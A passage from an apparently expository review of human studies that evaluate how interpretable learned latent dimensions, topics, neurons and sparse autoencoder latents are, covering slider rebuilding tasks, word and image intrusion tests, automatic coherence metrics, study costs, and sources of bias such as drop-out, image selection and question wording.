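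Understanding is still the more plausible explanation for much of the difference between the models at the extremes. Students correctly named the controls of the ground-truth models and then used them accordingly, which luck can't explain. For models with similar completion rates, the rate probably reflects both understanding and easy search. It is stronger evidence of understanding when the students' labels and learning support the same conclusion.

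### More sliders on realistic faces

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) adapted the rebuilding task to test interfaces instead of models. It hid the agreement figure because some earlier participants had watched only this number and ignored what the sliders did. The 138 online participants had to compare the two images by eye and decide for themselves whether to mark a target as done or skip it.

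The images were faces from StyleGAN2, a large GAN, and each slider moved the face along a direction that GANSpace found in the model. Each participant rebuilt faces with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders, once with plain sliders and once with "filmstrip" sliders, which show five preview images along the track. All sliders started in the middle, and the target differed from that position by a random amount on each slider.

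Each additional slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19% and the number of switches between sliders by 27%. If the first figure holds across the whole range, ten plain sliders require nearly five times as many actions as one. The final slider positions were also further from the correct ones. Some of this is expected because each new slider adds a setting that can be wrong, but the finished faces also resembled their targets less, as measured by a face-recognition model. With each extra slider, the odds that a participant would finish a target rather than skip it fell by about 30%, although most people still reported success.

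Participants always started with one slider and worked up to ten. Practice should have made the later tasks easier, so the effect of adding sliders may be larger than measured, unless participants were also getting tired. Dang and colleagues concluded that five to ten sliders can be challenging, and recommended showing at most three to five at once in products for general users.

These results are consistent with those for the semi-supervised MNIST model, even though its completion rates changed little between five and ten dimensions. Several of that model's additional sliders did almost nothing, whereas each new StyleGAN2 slider changed the face and had its own target value. The number of dimensions with a visible effect is therefore more informative than the total.

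Individual sliders also seemed harder to interpret when there were more of them. Each additional slider cut the odds of a higher rating for "I could interpret which feature individual sliders represented" by about a third. The later sliders may have had less obvious meanings, but the first few followed the same directions in every task. How well people understand a dimension may therefore depend partly on how many others they are handling at once, and a test of one traversal at a time would miss this effect.

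A filmstrip is essentially a traversal attached to a slider, so this study also shows what traversals add when people can already move the sliders. With plain sliders, participants tended to work down the list, but with filmstrips they chose more selectively and needed about 17% fewer actions. They weren't significantly faster or more accurate. The filmstrips took up to 2.5 seconds to update, which may have offset some of the time they saved.

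Of the 78 participants who suggested improvements, 35% still wanted labels to tell them what the sliders meant. Dang and colleagues think the previews mainly taught people how to operate the sliders and didn't necessarily help them explain what each one did. Similarly, the students could use certain MNIST controls that they couldn't name.

Researchers still use the rebuilding task. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 university students to rebuild six pictures of wild animals twice, once with GANSlider and once with a new interface. Both interfaces used eight dimensions. GANSlider's sliders follow the same directions throughout the latent space. In the new interface, users first choose a region on a map of the latent space, then adjust the image along directions calculated for that region.

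Li and colleagues concluded that the new interface improved users' control and understanding. But the interface also replaced sliders with grids of images, and the map lets people start from an animal that already resembles the target. The comparison therefore can't show whether the local directions themselves are easier to understand.

### Exploring without a target

In another kind of study, people explore a latent space and then answer questions about it. Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, gave 16 computer scientists two tools for investigating an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories. One was a static map of existing images, made with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. The other used a β-VAE, so participants could also generate images at points between them and watch one category gradually turn into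 another. Each participant used both tools, one with handwritten digits and the other with pictures of clothing.

The interactive tool helped most when participants had to work out how an image would have to change for the classifier to put it in a different category. Average scores were 63% with the static map and 90% with the interactive tool. The difference was statistically significant, but with only 16 participants its size is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 4 to 52 percentage points). The tools did not differ significantly when participants had to find the boundary between two categories or rank pairs of categories by similarity.

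Generated images could also mislead people. In another task, participants ranked three regions of the map by how much they trusted the classifier there. One region contained no real images. After seeing generated images that the classifier labelled confidently, nine participants ranked this region higher. Five placed it above the region where real images from several categories overlapped, and four placed it above the region where all the real images belonged to a single category. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how close they are to real data.

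The study supports the idea that people learn more by changing images themselves than by looking at a fixed display, at least for questions about how images change. It doesn't test whether they understand individual latent dimensions. The digit model had only two dimensions, but the clothing model had 16, which the tool combined into two directions for the map. Participants didn't have to describe a dimension or predict its effect for either model.

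## Odd-one-out tests in topic models and neural networks

In an odd-one-out test, researchers show people several examples that score high on a latent factor and one "intruder" that scores low, then count how often people find the intruder. If the high-scoring examples share something recognisable, the intruder should stand out. Unlike a traversal or a slider, the test needs no decoder, so it also works for models that only analyse existing data. Cognitive scientists use a similar task to derive dimensions from human judgements rather than to test dimensions learned by a model.

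### Finding the word that does not belong

The test began with topic models, which compress documents into a few themes. Each topic is a latent dimension that gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, and the model describes a document as a mixture of topics. Researchers usually print a topic's most probable words and let readers supply the meaning. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, turned these lists into a task called word intrusion:

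1. Choose a topic and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that it doesn't stand out just because it is rare.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask which one does not belong.

In one odd-one-out test, the words are dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, and most people pick "apple". With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, people can only guess and have a one-in-six chance of being right.

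Eight people answered each question, and the share who found the intruder is the topic's model precision. If all eight guessed independently, at least four would be right only about 3% of the time. A precision of 0.5 is therefore fairly good evidence that people weren't just guessing on a single topic, although one or two topics out of 50 would reach it by luck if everyone guessed on all of them.

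Scores below chance are also informative. One topic's top words were committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one found the real intruder. They agreed on a theme rather than guessing, and the model had included a word that didn't fit that theme.

### Better predictions, less coherent topics

Before this study, researchers mostly judged topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the words of documents it hasn't seen. Chang and colleagues compared this measure with human answers for three types of model. They trained each type with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles.

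The correlated topic model (CTM), which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted unseen words best. But people found the odd word out less often in its topics than in those of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a simpler and widely used model. Models with higher likelihood tended to have lower model precision (the share of people who picked the odd word), partly because models with more topics predicted better but split the themes more finely.

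The result shows that likelihood is a poor guide to which topics people find coherent, but the differences in fit were too small to show that a much better model of the text would be harder to understand. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, CTM gave unseen words only about 4% more probability than LDA did.

Another possible reason for CTM's low precision is that its topics can be closely related, so an intruder from one may fit quite well into another. Because word intrusion scores depend on the intruder as well as the topic, a coherent topic can get a low score if the intruder is close in meaning to the topic's words.

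A second task, topic intrusion, tested whether people agreed with the topics a model assigned to a document. People read the title and first few sentences, then saw four topics and chose the one that didn't belong. The other three were the document's most prominent topics according to the model, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. CTM generally did worse here as well. People's choices closely matched LDA's topic assignments for the article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but not for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

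### The dispute over automatic coherence

Once likelihood had failed as a substitute for human judgement, researchers looked for a better one. The most common choice was normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often a topic's top words occur near one another in a large collection of text. For two words, it is

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] / −log P(a, b).

P(a) is the share of short stretches of text that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. Suppose "dog" and "cat" each occur in 1% of the stretches. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.01%, and the score would be 0. If they occur together in 0.1%, ten times as often, the score is log 10 / log 1,000, or about 0.33. The score is 1 if the two words only occur together. The topic's score combines the scores for all pairs of its top words.

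A 2014 study found that such scores correlated with human judgements, and developers of topic models largely stopped using human evaluations. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers on neural topic models. All claimed more coherent topics than earlier methods, but none included a systematic human evaluation. The 2014 study had tested only older models. Neural models often use word representations that are mathematically close to the co-occurrence statistics in NPMI, so they might score well without producing topics that help a reader.

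Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, training each on newspaper articles and on Wikipedia. At least 15 crowd workers judged each topic in each of two tasks, which were word intrusion and rating how related the topic's words were on a scale from 1 to 3.

D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI scores, and LDA was clearly second. In the human evaluations, however, D-VAE did better on word intrusion, LDA did better on ratings, and the differences were smaller than NPMI suggested. When NPMI was calculated from full collections of newspaper or Wikipedia articles, its rank correlation with human scores was between 0.27 and 0.43 for intrusion and between 0.34 and 0.48 for ratings.

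These correlations are positive, but too weak for the metrics to reliably rank two similar models. To estimate how often a metric would produce a false winner, the researchers repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. Depending on the task and the version of the metric, 19% to 48% of the significant differences in metric scores had no corresponding meaningful difference in human scores.

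The topics with the largest disagreements help explain why.

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (1–3) | Workers who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, market, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, board_of_directors | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
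| city, mayor, officials, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

NPMI gives high scores to words that occur almost exclusively together, such as the abbreviations in company reports, even if few people know them. Workers said they were familiar with the words in over 90% of answers for LDA and ETM, but in only 70% for D-VAE. D-VAE's human scores rose when the researchers left out answers from people who didn't know the words, but the metrics still showed larger differences between models than the human scores did.

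The human tests in the table also give conflicting results for some topics. Workers rated the words from death notices as closely related, yet only 23% found the intruder, barely more than the 17% expected from guessing. Most workers found the intruder among the company abbreviations but gave that topic a low rating, perhaps because an ordinary word looks out of place among abbreviations. The second and third topics make sense to someone who knows that newspapers print property listings and death notices. An intrusion score therefore depends on what the participants know about the data, and crowd workers may underestimate a topic that a specialist would recognise.

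Hoyle and colleagues also calculated that a reliable comparison needs at least 15 people per topic, so the eight used in the 2009 and 2014 studies were too few. This weakens the detailed rankings in both. The case against relying on a single automatic score is stronger, because the newer study reached the same conclusion with more people and a different kind of score.

### Choosing an image instead of a word

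Neural networks that classify photographs have thousands of units, each responding more strongly to some images than others. A unit here is either a single artificial neuron or a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Researchers usually interpret a unit by looking at the images that activate it most.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, turned this into a two-choice test. One side of the screen showed up to nine images that strongly activated a unit, and the other side often showed up to nine that activated it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme. Participants had to choose the one that strongly activated the unit, so guessing was right 50% of the time.

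The study was small, with 10 people in the first experiment and 23 in the second. In the first, participants were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, but only 82% of the time when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Without any examples they did little better than chance, so the two photographs alone were not enough to work out the answer. People who knew this kind of network did no better than people who didn't, which suggests that the task requires less background knowledge than the one with newspaper topics.

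*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine networks. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. When the examples were photographs, workers answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The networks differed greatly in size, training data and accuracy at classifying images, but none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, which Borowski and colleagues had also used.

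### Single units or combinations of units

One possible reason for the lack of progress is that single units are the wrong thing to test. A network can store more patterns than it has units by spreading each pattern over several units, which researchers call superposition. A unit may then respond to several unrelated patterns, and a direction that combines units may be easier to understand than any single unit.

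Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared single units with directions in a study of 481 participants. They took 80 units from each of two networks and, for each unit, looked for common patterns of activity among the images that activated it most. They compared the unit with the direction for the most frequent pattern. Each participant did a two-choice version of the task, either for single units or for directions.

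| Experiment | Network | Accuracy, single units | Accuracy, directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Similar subjects on both sides | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Similar subjects on both sides | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments address a weakness in the original task. If the strongly activating images show many things but the weakly activating ones all show monkeys, a participant can reject the new photograph of a monkey without knowing what the unit responds to. The researchers therefore chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories. They judged this only partly successful, but directions kept their advantage.

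ResNet50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly when people judged single units, but ResNet50 was more interpretable when they judged directions. This supports the idea that superposition had hidden a difference between the networks. The study doesn't show that every direction in a layer would be equally interpretable, since the researchers selected one direction to match each unit.

### When guessing is right more than half the time

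The same group later measured how much people gain from elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), participants did the original task, but with images from the middle of the unit's activation range in place of the strongly activating examples. These images give little or no information about what the unit responds to, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, another of the nine networks in the 2023 study.

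The measured baselines change the comparison between the two networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32's is about 26 points above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the order reverses. But ViT-B/32's lower baseline also left more room for improvement. As a share of the possible improvement, the scores are almost equal, at about 58% for ResNet-50 and 57% for ViT-B/32. It is therefore safer to conclude that ResNet-50's lead disappears than that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

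Odd-one-out tests have an advantage over traversal ratings because their chance level can be calculated, while traversal ratings need a measured baseline. However, the calculated level is correct only if participants have no other clues about which item is the odd one out.

### Tests on sparse autoencoder latents

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used sparse autoencoders to look for directions in a model's internal values. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites these values as a longer list of latents, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each latent responds to a single concept.

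Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted word intrusion to test 56 latents from a small language model. Each question had four short texts that activated a latent and one that did not, with some words highlighted in all five. Human accuracy was 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. It was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for only one in seven. An AI model given the same test produced a similar ranking of the latents. The main weakness is that the researchers answered the questions themselves, and people without their experience might have done worse.

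In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues used a related task to test latents in vision models. They gave participants no alternatives to choose from, so participants could not answer by elimination. Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a latent, heatmaps showing where in those images it was active, and a synthetic image. They then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph. In a separate task, they described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

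| Vision model | Location score (0–100) | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are general-purpose models that learned without category labels. All four scored lower than ViT-B, which is about the same size, on both location and similarity of descriptions. The clearest latents tended to be active in a small part of the image, such as one part of an object. People were most confident about DINOv2's latents, but its location score was the lowest, so people can feel sure about a latent and still be wrong about it.

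The location score gives 50 points to a click where the latent's activity equals its average for the image, and 100 to a click at the peak. The researchers treat 50 as the chance level, but a random click would usually score less. If 70% of an image lies below the average, which can happen when activity is concentrated in one place, random clicks would average about 40. This makes the test slightly harder for models with concentrated activity, so it can't explain why ViT-B did best. The choice of latents might have helped ViT-B, because the researchers selected those that mattered most for sorting photographs into categories, the task ViT-B was trained for.

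Other studies of vision latents have used less demanding tests. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students judged whether latents and single units were interpretable by answering yes, maybe or no, so their answers could not be marked right or wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), 71 people compared two sets of images and chose the one more focused on a single thing. Their majority answer matched an automatic score of image similarity in 79% of cases. This supports the score as a measure of how alike the images look to people, but participants did not have to say what a set had in common or recognise it in a new image.

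### Below the top of the range

Most of these tests use only the highest and lowest values of a latent dimension. Word intrusion uses the five or ten most probable words of a topic, and the standard image task uses the photographs that activate a unit most and least. A unit might respond most strongly to dogs and less strongly to fur, carpets and grass. People who recognised the dogs would get a perfect score without understanding most of what activates the unit. A traversal at least shows the values in between.

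To check how much this matters, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their test for two networks, keeping the same examples but using less extreme photographs as the choices. Accuracy fell sharply even when the correct photograph still activated the unit more than 99% of images do, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic examples, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The units that people understood best in the standard test were not reliably the ones for which accuracy stayed high in the harder versions. An accuracy of 80% on the standard test is therefore evidence about only a small part of a unit's behaviour.

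The harder task may be a little unfair because it asks people to judge moderate values from examples of extreme ones. Paulo and Belrose avoided this by dividing each latent's active range into ten parts and taking all four activating texts from the same part. Accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and 65% overall, so people could often recognise what the weaker examples had in common.

People can give a latent a sensible name and still expect it to respond where it doesn't. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 people to explain two latents from a vision model and then predict, on a scale from 0 to 2, how strongly each would respond in different parts of new images. Most people correctly identified the concepts as branches and water. On average, their predictions correlated with the real values at 0.51 for branches and 0.63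 for water, where random answers would give about 0. But six of the 20 test images did not activate the latent at all, and only seven people recognised all or nearly all of these. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the rest. The figures are rough because the study tested only two latents.

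## What the studies cost and what biases them

Kim and Mnih rejected human evaluation in 2018 as too slow and too subjective. Published human studies give enough detail to check both complaints. The complaint about slowness is mostly wrong for a comparison of a few models, which costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. Subjectivity is a more serious problem, because the choice of which pictures to show and whose answers to count can change the results considerably.

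### Pay and time

Ross and colleagues aimed to pay active crowd workers at least $15 an hour. On dSprites and Sinelines, workers earned $6 for either a guessing task, which took 13 minutes on average, or a rebuilding task, which took 18. On MNIST, workers earned $3.75 for about 15 minutes, but the slowest 5% took more than 38 minutes, so they earned less than $6 an hour. Students who thought aloud received $15 an hour in the pilot study and $20 in the larger MNIST study.

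Researchers also have to recruit extra people because they discard some participants' answers. Ross and colleagues recruited 115 people and kept 90 in their first crowd study, and recruited 156 and kept 105 in the second. If they paid everyone in full, the two studies cost $690 and $585 in wages.

Short written descriptions are cheap. Schwettmann and colleagues paid $0.06 for each, so their 5,120 descriptions of changes to scenes cost about $307. To measure agreement, they used ten descriptions for each of 1,800 directions, which would have cost another $1,080 at the same rate.

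The quickest method is for one person to inspect everything. Voynov and Babenko report that this takes about ten minutes for 128 directions, or less than five seconds each. At that speed, one person would need about 156 hours for the 120,000 traversal rows that the 12,000 models of Locatello and colleagues would produce. Kim and Mnih were therefore right about surveys on that scale, especially since five seconds is hardly enough to check whether a direction works on several starting images.

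### A budget for comparing seven models

The budget below is for comparing seven models with the rebuilding task, as Ross and colleagues did on MNIST. It adds 20% for the crowd platform's fee, because Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) paid workers $0.05 per task and the platform $0.01 in *Beyond Top Activations*.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 156 recruits × $3.75 | $585 |
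| Platform fee | 20% of $585 | $117 |
| Think-aloud sessions | 10 students × 1 hour × $20 | $200 |
| Total | | $902 |

This budget assumes one dataset, one trained copy of each model, 15 usable participants per model, the same drop-out rate as in the original study and full pay for everyone who takes part. Copies trained from different random starts can learn different dimensions, so a fair comparison of training methods would need several copies of each model. Using five would raise the crowd costs from $702 to $3,510.

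Fifteen people per model are too few to distinguish similar models, such as the two five-dimensional β-TCVAEs. Individual completion rates had a standard deviation of about 0.25. A study would need about 81 usable participants per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 0.11 between those two models at the usual 5% threshold. Testing seven models would require about 840 recruits and $3,800 in pay and fees.

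The budget leaves out the researchers' time, which may well be the largest cost. The rebuilding task needs a model that responds immediately in a web browser, a suitable similarity measure, and pilot tests to set the threshold. Running the model is now the easier part. Ross and colleagues converted theirs to a browser format, and only two of several hundred users reported problems.

### People who drop out

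On MNIST, Ross and colleagues kept only participants who had rebuilt at least one of the seven digits. The rule was partly meant to filter out people who gave up completely on very hard models, but giving up is evidence that a model is hard to use. The study kept 88% of participants for the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model but only 42% for the ten-dimensional autoencoder. With 15 people left in each group, that implies about 17 recruits for the first model and 36 for the second.

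To correct for this, one can put the excluded people back into the average with a completion rate of zero:

- autoencoder: 0.35 × 0.42 ≈ 0.15
- semi-supervised model: 0.71 × 0.88 ≈ 0.62.

The semi-supervised model's completion rate was about twice the autoencoder's before the correction and is about four times as high after it.

The correction assumes that every excluded person failed because the model was too hard. Ross and colleagues noticed another cause. Several participants who used InfoGAN or the semi-supervised model never touched the digit buttons, apparently because the practice questions had not included any. Others may not have tried. If the 12% missing from the semi-supervised group were all excluded for these reasons, and the same share of the autoencoder group was excluded for carelessness, the semi-supervised model's figure would stay at 0.71 and the autoencoder's would be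 about 0.17. Under either assumption, the published figures make the autoencoder look much better than it was.

Drop-out also affects the comparison of displays in the guessing task, where the researchers excluded anyone who got the practice questions wrong. They kept 91% of those who saw exemplars but only 71% of those who saw traversals. The traversal group was therefore more strictly selected, yet it gave fewer correct answers on dSprites. Without the exclusions, the advantage of exemplars might have been larger.

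A better exclusion rule would use a test that doesn't depend on the model under study, such as a practice round with an easy model that has every type of control. Researchers can also report the results with and without the excluded people.

### How precise the scores are

A mean opinion score comes from a limited number of directions, so a new set of directions from the same method would give a slightly different score. If each direction counts as a single yes or no, the standard error for a share p over K directions is

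√(p(1 − p)/K).

The 64 directions that Voynov and Babenko's method learned on MNIST scored 0.47. The standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53/64), or about 0.06, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.35 to 0.59. The sampling error from using only 64 directions is smaller if the assessors often disagreed, because averaging each direction's eleven marks then brings the directions' scores closer together.

However, the calculation does not account for the same eleven people rating all the directions. A strict panel would lower every score, and rating more directions would not correct this. If the share of directions each assessor accepts had a standard deviation of 0.15 across assessors, the panel would add an error of 0.15/√11, or about 0.045, and the total would rise to almost 0.08. Voynov and Babenko published neither standard errors nor a measure of agreement, so the real figure is unknown.

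The simple calculation is still useful for judging differences. On MNIST, the score was 0.58 when the method learned 32 directions and 0.47 when it learned 64. The difference is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that fewer directions are better. On BigGAN, the score rose from 0.38 with 60 directions to 0.75 with 90, a difference of nearly five standard errors, which is far too much for the choice of directions alone to explain. How strict the panel is matters less in such comparisons if the same people rate both sets.

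Agreement between raters also needs a correction for chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 directions. They both say yes to 20 and no to 60, and each says yes to 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80%, but each says yes 30% of the time, so they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% even if their answers were unrelated. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

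κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

The correction matters most when raters reject nearly everything. Two people who each accept a random 10% of the directions agree 82% of the time, slightly more than the pair above, but their kappa is 0.

### Getting more from noisy raters

In a recent crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well workers agreed when judging short text explanations for neurons in vision models. Workers saw an explanation, such as "lizard", and selected the images that fitted it. In a validation test with fairly unambiguous concepts, Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.395 for the workers and 0.774 for three of the researchers, who rated some of the same material. In the main study, the workers' kappa fell to 0.274 for one network and 0.191 for the other. The researchers attribute this partly to careless answers and partly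 to vague explanations, such as "Undetermined Selectivity".

Most earlier crowd studies of neuron explanations showed raters only the images that activate a neuron most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives low cost as one of the main reasons, since this method needs no labels for other images. Oikarinen and colleagues instead wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across all 50,000 images in a dataset. With three raters per image at $0.004 per rating, that would cost $600 per explanation.

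Random sampling would be cheaper, but it works badly for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image, to help choose the sample. They favoured images likely to affect the correlation most, judging by the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate. When calculating the correlation, they gave an image ten times as likely to be sampled one tenth of the weight. This produced the same accuracy with about one thirteenth of the images.

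The second problem is wrong answers. The workers' error rate was about 23%. If 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept, one such worker would correctly select about 8 of them and wrongly select about 228 others. A majority vote among three workers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers instead calculated the probability that the concept is present, given the ratings R:

P(present | R) = P(R | present) · P(present) / P(R).

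If a concept is present in 5% of images and two of three workers select an image, a majority vote counts the concept as present, but this formula gives only a 15% probability that it is. If all three select the image, the probability is 66%. Combining ratings this way cut the number needed per image to about a third.

According to *Beyond Top Activations*, the two techniques together reduced the cost of evaluating 1,000 explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160. An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimated the workers' error rate at only 13% from a test on five neurons. The later estimate came from ten neurons, so a small pilot can easily mislead researchers about how reliable raters are.

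The savings also depend on SigLIP, which can introduce its own bias. The researchers used it to choose images and, in their main results, to set the starting probability for each image. The best explanation method in the study also used SigLIP to produce its explanations and significantly outperformed every other method. When all images had the same starting probability, it still had the highest average on both networks, but its lead over the strongest rival was no longer significant. The lead may have lost significance because the scores were noisier, or because the starting probabilities from SigLIP had favoured explanations produced with SigLIP.

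For traversals, researchers could borrow the idea of choosing informative starting images and correcting for that choice. The formula for combining ratings is harder to transfer because it needs an error rate, which Oikarinen and colleagues estimated by comparing answers with known image labels. There are no known labels for whether a direction is interpretable. A task with a right answer, such as finding the picture that matches a name, would let researchers estimate the error rate.

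### Which pictures the raters see

Adding raters can't correct the bias from choosing the best pictures. Voynov and Babenko looked for useful directions by sorting them by Direction Variation Naturalness, looking through the pictures and highlighting the most interesting ones. This is a sensible way to find a tool such as background removal, but it can also make a weak method look good. If only 5% of 128 directions had a clear effect, a figure could still show six good rows. A fairer figure would include randomly chosen rows and give the number of directions the researchers examined.

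The number of starting images matters for a similar reason. If a direction works on 80% of images, it will work on all of three randomly chosen images about half the time, but on all of ten only 11% of the time. Voynov and Babenko used ten starting images per assessor, which is a fairly demanding test of consistency and much stricter than a figure showing two or three. Researchers should draw the starting images at random and use the same ones for every method they compare.

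The range of the traversal can favour some directions over others. Voynov and Babenko used a standard distance to measure how far BigGAN's images moved from real photographs as the shift grew. The distance was 10.2 with no shift. At a shift of 12, it rose to 15.3 for the lighting direction and 44.2 for vertical movement. A rater who saw both directions over this range might reject vertical movement because the images looked unrealistic, even if its meaning was clear. Their assessors saw shifts of up to 8, although the method had trained only on shifts of up to 6. One remedy is to set the range by a rule before looking at any traversals. Ross and colleagues, for example, ran theirs between low and high percentiles of the values found in real data.

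A model can also score better in human tests by capturing less of the variation in the data. Borji (2018) warns in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* that asking people to tell generated images from real ones may favour a model that produces only a narrow range of images. Traversals have a related problem, since a model that never learned rotation has no rotation row that could confuse participants. Publishing the reconstruction error next to the human scores, as Ross and colleagues did for most of their models, helps readers notice when a model is simple because it leaves things out.

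### Who answers, and what they are asked

Specialists such as Voynov and Babenko's assessors know what kinds of change to expect, so they may recognise a direction that would puzzle others. Ross and colleagues found some evidence against a large effect, since the models they tested ranked in broadly the same order with computer science students and with crowd workers. But about four in five of those crowd workers had at least a bachelor's degree, so they weren't typical of the public either.

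Oikarinen and colleagues warn that people without specialist knowledge, such as crowd workers, may favour simple descriptions over more accurate ones. The best raters are therefore the people who will use the dimension, such as radiologists for medical scans, even though they cost more. Using a study's authors as raters is riskier because their high agreement may partly reflect shared expectations.

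The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Voynov and Babenko asked whether a direction affected a single, easily interpreted factor, and Ross and colleagues asked students how much they agreed with the statement "I understood what many of the dimensions meant". Both questions include the result the researchers hoped for. A more neutral question would be "What changes, if anything?" Neither study tried a second wording, so the size of any effect is unknown. Morrison, Tang and colleagues (2022) note in *Reproducible Subjective Evaluation* that papers routinely omit how researchers screened participants, assigned examples to them and worded the instructions. Without the wording, readers often can't judge this bias.

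People can also see meaning in changes that have none. The best check is to mix random directions in with the learned ones without telling raters which is which. Anyone who decides whether two written labels mean the same thing should be blinded in the same way.

A mediocre direction might look clear to raters who have just seen a series of random controls. Morrison and colleagues warn that including much worse examples in a rating study pushes the ratings of the new method towards those of the best examples. They recommend including the same kinds of very good and very bad examples in each study, so that raters use the scale in a similar way. For traversals, the good example could be a known factor, such as size in dSprites, and the bad one a random direction. When two methods score about the same, asking raters to choose between them is a more sensitive test than collecting separate ratings.

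The order in which participants see the models also matters, because people learn at first and tire later. Ross and colleagues showed the models in random order and asked about difficulty after each one. They asked again at the end but left those answers out of their main results, partly because participants said they had forgotten the first model by then.

### Feeling that one understands

Even unbiased raters can be wrong about their own understanding, because people tend to overestimate how well they could explain something. Psychologists call this the "illusion of explanatory depth". Ross and colleagues argued that the illusion would not explain why their students independently gave similar labels to the controls they felt they understood. This argument is weaker for the β-TCVAE, whose labels were less consistent than the semi-supervised model's. One student felt able to write down and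 remember what the β-TCVAE's controls did, but worried that this account might be wrong.

The remedy is to have people predict something they haven't seen. Schwettmann and colleagues did this by testing their names on new workers. With a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, workers failed to recognise only about 6% of the named changes, but these included changes with familiar names such as "leaf" and "roof".

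Such tests need enough answers to be reliable. With 15 answers per name and a 25% chance of guessing correctly, at least 8 must be right before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. Workers found the change named "larger" in cottages 7 times out of 15, and guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The average over many names is much more reliable than the result for any one name.

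### Many tests on few people

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across their experiments. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 22 tests would be significant by chance even if the models did not differ. To prevent this, the researchers divided 0.05 by 435 and used a threshold of 0.00011.

Such a strict threshold makes real differences easy to miss with only 15 people per model. On MNIST, the difference in completion rate between the five-dimensional autoencoder and the semi-supervised model had a p-value of 0.0006, so even one of the largest gaps in the study did not count as significant.

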